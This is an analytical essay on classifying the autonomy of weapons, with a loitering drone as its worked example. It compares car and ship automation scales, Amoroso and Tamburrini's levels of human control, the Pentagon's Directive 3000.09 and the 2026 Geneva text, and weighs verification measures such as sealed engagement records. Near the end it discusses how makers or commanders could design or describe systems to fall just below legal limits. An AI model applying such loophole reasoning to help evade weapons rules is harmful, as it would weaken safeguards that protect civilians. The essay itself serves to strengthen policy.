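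Suppose the enemy jams 60 of 100 drones, and that 1% of attacks hit the wrong vehicle with an operator and 5% without one (these numbers are invented). If the jammed drones crash harmlessly, the other 40 attack and make 0.4 mistakes on average. If the jammed drones attack too, there are 60 more attacks, and the average rises to 3.4 mistakes. A commander might accept this in a desert with no civilians, but probably not beside a town.

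Armed forces therefore have a strong reason to define the domain broadly. If the maker writes "with or without a radio link", jamming doesn't take the drone outside its domain, so the drone needs no fallback. That definition would accurately describe the maker's intent, but it wouldn't improve the classifier.

### Choosing whom to attack

J3016 deliberately leaves out decisions about whether, when and where to travel, which is the biggest gap in the analogy. A level 5 car can drive anywhere, but it normally drives to an address its passenger has chosen. SAE International accepts that a computer may choose destinations for a fleet of taxis or delivery vehicles, but this doesn't raise the vehicles' level because choosing a destination isn't part of the driving task.

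Choosing a target is more like choosing a destination than like steering, so an SAE-style level for a drone would not show whether a person or the drone chose the target. Two drones that could fly equally well by themselves would have the same level, even if one flew to a tank that a person had selected and the other to whichever vehicle its software scored highest.

An automated car also has to recognise objects, but if it can't tell whether something is a child or a cardboard box, it can avoid it either way and lose little. A weapon's task is to hit something, and even a correct classification isn't enough to justify an attack. A correctly identified tank may be next to an ambulance, or its crew may be trying to surrender. A weapon would need a separate scale for the decision to attack, such as Sharkey's, alongside any level for how it flies.

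### A design domain for the example drone

Stated limits are easier to transfer to weapons than the levels are. The table below lists limits for a version of the example drone modified to have a safer fallback. The last column shows who or what could detect that a limit no longer holds.

| Condition | Limit | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | One approved square, 10 km by 10 km | The drone, if its navigation works |
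| Duration | 30 minutes of searching | The drone |
| Target type | Tanks that score above the threshold and that an operator confirms | The drone and the operator |
| Light and weather | Daylight, without fog or snow | The drone, in part |
| Surroundings | Open farmland, with no civilian traffic and no friendly tanks | The commander before launch; the operator, in part |
| Radio link | Working, with live video | The drone |
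| Fallback | Fly to a chosen empty field, disarm and crash | The drone, until three seconds before impact |

Under these limits, attacking after the link fails would be a fault, although the original drone is designed to do this. An investigator could check the drone's behaviour against the table without deciding how autonomous it was.

The condition on surroundings is the hardest to guarantee. A lorry at 40 km/h covers 20 km in 30 minutes. To be sure that no lorry will enter the square during the search, the commander needs to know that there is none in the square or within 20 km of its edges, an area of about 2,160 km², more than 21 times the size of the square. If the search lasts only five minutes, the distance falls to 3.3 km and the area to about 270 km². Limits on area and duration, which also appear in treaty proposals, are therefore useful mainly because they make the commander's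 knowledge less likely to go out of date.

The domain also needs named people who are responsible when something goes wrong. In J3016, the manufacturer defines the domain, and whoever dispatches a driverless vehicle first checks that it is ready. SAE International describes these roles as technical, not legal, so a law or contract would have to assign the responsibility. The drone's maker could be responsible for any attack outside the limits the drone is supposed to enforce, and the commander for launching it where the other limits didn't hold.

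Someone with authority must also find out about failures. In Waymo's case, a video of the car and the highway patrol circulated widely, and the state could restrict the company's permit within a week. A drone's mistake may happen behind enemy lines and destroy much of the evidence. An armed force that adopts design domains would also need to keep records and give someone the power to ground the drones, which is harder than adopting the domains.

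### Degrees of autonomy for ships

Civil shipping has a scale too. In 2018 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, described four degrees of autonomy for a review of how its existing rules would apply to autonomous ships:

1. The crew operate the ship, with some automated functions.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, with seafarers on board who can take over.
3. People elsewhere control the ship, with no seafarers on board.
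4. The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The second and third degrees differ in where people are, not in how much the ship does without them. J3016 treats these questions separately and doesn't count remote driving as automation. A ship that someone steers from shore could be at the third degree of the maritime scale but at level 0 on an equivalent of the car scale. An ordinary remotely piloted military drone would be classified the same way.

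The maritime degrees show whether anyone on board could take over, which matters a great deal if the link fails mid-ocean. The organization also accepted that a ship could operate at more than one degree during a voyage, much as a car's level changes with the feature in use.

Stopping, which J3016 treats as a safe state, can also be dangerous for a ship. A ship that stops its engines in a storm may drift onto rocks, and one that stops in a narrow channel may block it. Drafts of the organization's later code for autonomous ships used the more flexible terms "operational envelope" and "fallback state". A ship's fallback might be to anchor, hold its position or head for open water, depending on where it is. This is closer to what a loitering drone needs than a rule to pull over and stop, although the ship, unlike the drone, doesn't have to choose a target.

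## Autonomy levels as legal limits on weapons

Proposals for new law on autonomous weapons mostly concern the choice of target, which the scales for cars and ships leave out. In *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a treaty that would use levels to regulate this choice. They slightly modify Sharkey's five levels of human control and work out which level the treaty should require for different uses of a weapon.

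| Level | Who does what | When the law would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Against targets that people chose in advance, or where a person has confirmed that there are no civilians |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it | In defence of sites and vehicles with people in them |
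| 5 | A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | Never |

States would have to agree on each exception to the first two levels and write it into the rules.

### Rules about mission, place and manner

Amoroso and Tamburrini don't think one level suits every weapon. The Dutch government had argued that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. That may be true of an attack on a bridge at a known location, but a weapon that looks for its own targets among civilians would do so unsupervised. Requiring level 1 or 2 for every weapon would be too strict, because it would ban defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, which may have only seconds to respond and whose lawfulness nobody had disputed.

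They therefore propose a set of "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes a particular use of a weapon:

- its mission, including whether it attacks or defends, whether people chose the target in advance, and whether the target has people in it;
- the place, including whether civilians or friendly forces are there;
- the manner in which it works, including whether it loiters, relies on machine learning or operates in a swarm.

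The "then" part states the level of control that the law requires.

If an air force sends a missile against a bridge that analysts mapped weeks ago, people have already chosen the target, so level 3 is enough. The operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed, for example that no refugees are crossing. If the air force sends the same missile to look for lorries on the road to the bridge, nobody has chosen a target yet, so the default applies.

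Level 3 is also the minimum in a desert or on the high seas, once a person has confirmed that there are no civilians. Someone still has to approve each attack, because soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight may be present.

Existing law has a similar condition in the protocol on incendiary weapons, which is part of the convention under which the Geneva talks are held. The protocol forbids attacks with air-delivered incendiary weapons on military targets within a concentration of civilians. This rule depends on the target's location, so it doesn't need to specify a level of autonomy.

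Level 5 stays forbidden even if a commander limits the area and time beforehand, unless the limits are so tight that a person is still clearly choosing the target. For example, a salvo of homing missiles can divide the tanks in a column among themselves so that no two hit the same tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as level 1, even though it looks like level 5, because a person ordered the destruction of that particular column.

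They don't extend this to a missile that searches a designated "kill box" for any valid target. The British Brimstone missile can do this. An early version had no other mode, which conflicted with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser.

One weakness of the exception for defence is that it depends on the type of target, which the weapon's own computer usually determines. In April 2003 a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and its interceptor hit an F/A-18. A rule that permitted automatic fire only at missiles wouldn't have prevented that launch, because the launch would have complied with it.

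### The example drone under the scheme

The example drone attacks vehicles with people in them, and nobody picks the vehicles before launch. It also loiters and uses a trained classifier, both of which Amoroso and Tamburrini treat as strong reasons to insist on level 1 or 2.

| Situation | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Link working, several suspected tanks on the screen | 2 | Allowed |
| Link working, one suspected tank at a time, over farmland | 3 | Forbidden |
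| Link working, one at a time, over desert confirmed free of civilians | 3 | Unclear |
| Link jammed | 5 | Forbidden everywhere |

The third row is unclear because the place permits level 3 but the manner of operation counts against it. Amoroso and Tamburrini don't specify which factor should take priority, and a treaty would have to.

Which of the first two rows applies can depend on how many targets the drone happens to find. If it finds four suspected tanks, the operator chooses from a list, but if it finds only one, the list has a single entry, so the operator is approving the program's choice, which is level 3.

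Even the first row applies only if the drone meets the treaty's design requirements. The drone would have to give operators understandable information about how it processes data and explain why it recommends an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote in 2019 that deep neural networks, the usual basis of image classifiers, mostly couldn't do this, and that weapons that don't do it are incompatible with meaningful human control. A score of 91% for "tank" hardly explains a recommendation to attack, so a drone that can offer nothing more fails in every row.

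The rules apply to each use of a weapon, but a commander who launches the drone described in the last row doesn't know whether the link will hold. The legality of the launch would therefore have to depend partly on what the drone does when the link fails. If the maker reprogrammed the drone to fly to an empty field and disarm itself, jamming would no longer put it at level 5.

### The Pentagon's directive

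The U.S. Department of Defense regulates autonomous weapons under *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive classifies weapons by whether they can select and engage targets by themselves once switched on, not by numbered levels. If an operator selects the targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous.

The directive defines a "specific target group" so that a commander can't claim to have selected the targets by ordering a drone to attack "tanks". An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but not a general class of targets or even one model of tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini make almost the same distinction between the missiles sent against one column and the missile that searches a defined area.

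Autonomous weapons normally need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires new reviews. The directive doesn't apply to mines at all, and it exempts four groups of weapons from these reviews:

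- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, or bases with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks by firing at equipment such as missiles;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles by firing at equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

Amoroso and Tamburrini accept level 4 to protect people. The Pentagon's third exemption goes further and covers an automatic gun that protects an uncrewed boat.

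The example drone would need both reviews, because the directive treats a weapon with autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. The officials would check, among other things, that it allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive has no scale for these levels. It lists jamming as a possible cause of failure and requires designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but adds that this doesn't require a weapon that never attacks. The officials could therefore approve the drone as it is. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

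Dropping numbered levels doesn't end arguments about which weapons are acceptable. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. The directive has also confused officials who have to apply it. Lawfare reports that the scope of the review in the original 2012 version was unclear, and that some department leaders took it as a barrier to developing autonomous systems at all.

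The definition of "fully autonomous" also affects company contracts. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressured Anthropic, an American AI company, which had refused to remove contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Such a term would cover a supervised missile defence if "fully autonomous" meant what the directive means by "autonomous", but not if it meant level 5. Just Security warns that people routinely conflate the directive's categories and recommends tightening the definitions.

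### Revising the directive in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and requires a review every year afterwards. The January 2023 text still appears to be the latest published version.

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rushed revision. He asked how the Pentagon would protect people if a new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The memorandum calls for "rigorous oversight", but Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that it doesn't specify who would carry it out or what it would involve.

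Some proposals would extend the directive to earlier steps of targeting. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would apply it to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that runs the whole targeting process as a weapon system in its own right. Either change could bring software like Maven under the directive. This would partly address Ekelhof's complaint that the debate concentrates on the last part of targeting.

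An internal policy is easy to update but also easy to weaken. A critic quoted by Small Wars Journal observed that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without congressional approval. Legislation summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory partly addresses this by requiring that the congressional defence committees be told of any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and its expected duration.

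### The Geneva expert group's text

A group of government experts on autonomous weapons, working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, had a mandate to agree by consensus on elements of a possible international instrument. The chair presented a "rolling text" in 2024, which the group then revised repeatedly, according to a United Nations transcript. The final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The next day, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text, The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

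The text's "characterisation" determines which weapons it covers, but a covered weapon isn't necessarily banned. Lundgren and Wood quote the final wording, under which a lethal autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Small changes to such wording can change which weapons are covered. In a draft dated December 2025, the chair restored the word "identify" next to "select and engage", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. A state could now argue that a weapon must do all three by itself to be covered. A Patriot crew can identify tracks by hand while leaving the engagement mode on automatic. The computer then selects and engages targets but doesn't identify them, so the battery might fall outside the Geneva characterisation although it meets the Pentagon's definition.

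The same draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), clarified that a weapon would still be covered if a person had set the parameters of its targets. Under this clause, the search area and minimum score that the example drone's commander sets would not exclude the drone from the characterisation.

Lundgren and Wood consider the final wording far too broad. Many weapons that fire only at objects can cause loss of life, for example when debris from an intercepted missile falls on a town. The criticism is fair, but a broad definition of scope does less harm than a broad ban, because the rules that follow the definition can treat missile defences leniently.

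The table compares the three approaches, assuming that the modified drone shows the operator a list of targets and meets Amoroso and Tamburrini's design requirements.

| Weapon | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Pentagon directive | Geneva text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example drone as built | Forbidden once the link fails | Two senior reviews | Covered |
| Example drone modified to disarm itself when the link fails | Allowed at level 2 | No senior review | Not covered |
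| Phalanx in automatic mode on a crewed ship | Allowed at level 4 | No senior review if the crew supervise it | Covered, on Lundgren and Wood's reading |

All three approaches separate the two drones, and only one of them needs numbers to do so.

### The November 2026 conference

Before the convention's review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. By the middle of the conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

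The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that military powers including the United States and Russia blocked the conference from authorising treaty negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons.

On 21 November the conference instead told the expert group to work out an instrument during 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay.

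Postponing the decision on whether the text will be legally binding keeps opponents of a treaty in the negotiations, but it makes drafting harder. A government may accept strict wording in a voluntary framework and resist the same wording in a treaty, so the drafters won't know whether its agreement would hold if the text became binding.

### Why a numbered limit is hard to enforce

An inspector can count missiles and estimate their range from their size and fuel, but can't see a weapon's level of autonomy from the outside, because it may be only a software setting. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot on the border with North Korea. It could reportedly work in a fully autonomous mode, although apparently nobody had activated this mode when they wrote. Even if an inspector found the robot set to wait for approval, its owner could change the setting the next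 day.

A law could ban the capability instead of the setting. But software can add the capability later to almost any armed drone with a camera and an autopilot. A ban that covered all such drones would include weapons that people control closely. The Pentagon can apply a capability test to its own weapons because its officials can see the designs and the code, but foreign inspectors would rarely get such access.

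DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been or would be subject to senior review. If the US government won't tell its own country's press which weapons it has reviewed, it is unlikely to tell a rival state how they work.

Any fixed limit also gives designers a reason to build systems that fall just below it. If the law bans level 3 over farmland, the maker of the example drone can program it to wait until the classifier has found two vehicles and then show them side by side. If the law bans level 4, the maker can add a button that approves every marked vehicle in the picture at once. The Pentagon's definition has a similar weakness, since a commander could describe 12 tanks scattered across a search area as one "formation".

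A level also records only whether someone approved an attack, so a two-second approval counts the same as a careful one. The law could require a minimum time for approval, but an operator can let that time pass without considering the attack.

Statistics can reveal careless approval over many attacks. As an invented example, suppose 5% of a program's proposals are wrong and a careful operator would refuse nine in ten of those. The operator would refuse 4.5% of all proposals, or nine in 200 on average. The chance that this operator would refuse none of 200 independent proposals is 0.955²⁰⁰, or about one in 10,000. A log with 200 approvals and no refusals would be strong evidence that nobody was really checking. But an inspector would need to know the program's error rate in that area, and couldn't tell from this method whether any single approval was careless.

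### Sealed records of attacks

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that states keep records of each engagement. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, who quote the proposal, states would make the records available to a treaty organisation on request when there is enough evidence to suspect "illegal autonomous operation". A record might contain the video the operator saw, the program's recommendation, and the time the operator approved the attack.

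Armed forces won't publish such material during a war, and a state that keeps it secret could alter it before handing it over. A cryptographic seal can keep the record secret and make later changes detectable. A computer uses a public formula, called a hash function, to turn the record into a short code, often 64 characters long. Changing a single pixel of the video would almost certainly give a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the video. The armed force gives the code to the treaty organisation soon after the attack and keeps the record. If a dispute arises years later, the armed force hands over the record, and the organisation calculates the code again. If the codes match, nobody has changed the record since it was sealed.

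The seal doesn't prove that the record was true. A state could stage an approval after the attack and seal the false record. Requiring the code within minutes would make this harder, but units under fire can't always communicate. A state might also seal nothing and deny that the attack took place, which might leave investigators with only debris as evidence.

Records are most likely to be missing when they matter most, after the example drone loses its link to the operator. While the link works, the control station can store everything the operator sees and does. Once jamming cuts it, the only record is on the drone, and the explosion probably destroys it. An inspector might learn that the link failed at 14:05, that a vehicle exploded at 14:12, and that the log contains no approval. This would be suspicious, but the state could reply that an artillery shell hit the vehicle.

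If records can be requested only on suspicion, a state has to show that an attack may have been illegally autonomous before it can see the evidence that would settle the matter. Random checks would avoid this problem, but states may refuse them because the checks would reveal more about each side's operations.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also propose a less intrusive measure, under which states would have to declare which weapons they use below the default level of human control and which exception they rely on. A false declaration would be hard to detect at first, but it would give other states a specific claim to check against later evidence.

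### Whether the law should use levels

The main argument for levels is that they make compromise possible. Governments that want to keep automatic missile defences have reason to oppose a rule requiring human approval for every shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that such governments would accept a strict default if the exceptions were clear. Levels give negotiators an ordered list of fallback positions, so a state that can't get level 2 for a certain use can still press for level 3. It is uncertain how much this would help, because the United States and Russia objected in November to having a binding mandate at all, and better exceptions may not change their minds.

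Amoroso and Tamburrini also argue that high levels of human control would tie the pace of attacks to human reaction times. This would reduce the danger that machines on both sides speed up a war until nobody can follow it. The argument applies best to a limit that all sides observe, because a force that waits for its operators may lose to one that doesn't.

However, the level numbers add little to the rules, because a treaty would have to define each level in words anyway. A treaty that said "a person must approve each attack" instead of "level 3" would lose nothing and would be easier to understand. Using words instead of numbers would also avoid disputes over whether "level 4" meant Sharkey's version or Amoroso and Tamburrini's.

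Detailed exceptions also go out of date. The Pentagon can review its directive every year, but a treaty body that works by consensus would need every member's agreement to change a rule about swarms or machine learning. The conditions on where a weapon may be used may last longer, because people will still be able to tell in 30 years whether a desert is free of civilians.

Negotiators could reasonably use levels to work out what they want and then write the result in plain words. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 most deserves a place in law. It depends on whether a weapon attacks when no operator responds, which a tester can check by jamming a sample drone and watching whether it attacks, without judging how carefully an operator was thinking. A rule based on this boundary would do nothing about careless approvals, and a state could still load different software after the test. But the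 rule would forbid the example drone as built, and its maker couldn't get around it by changing the screen.
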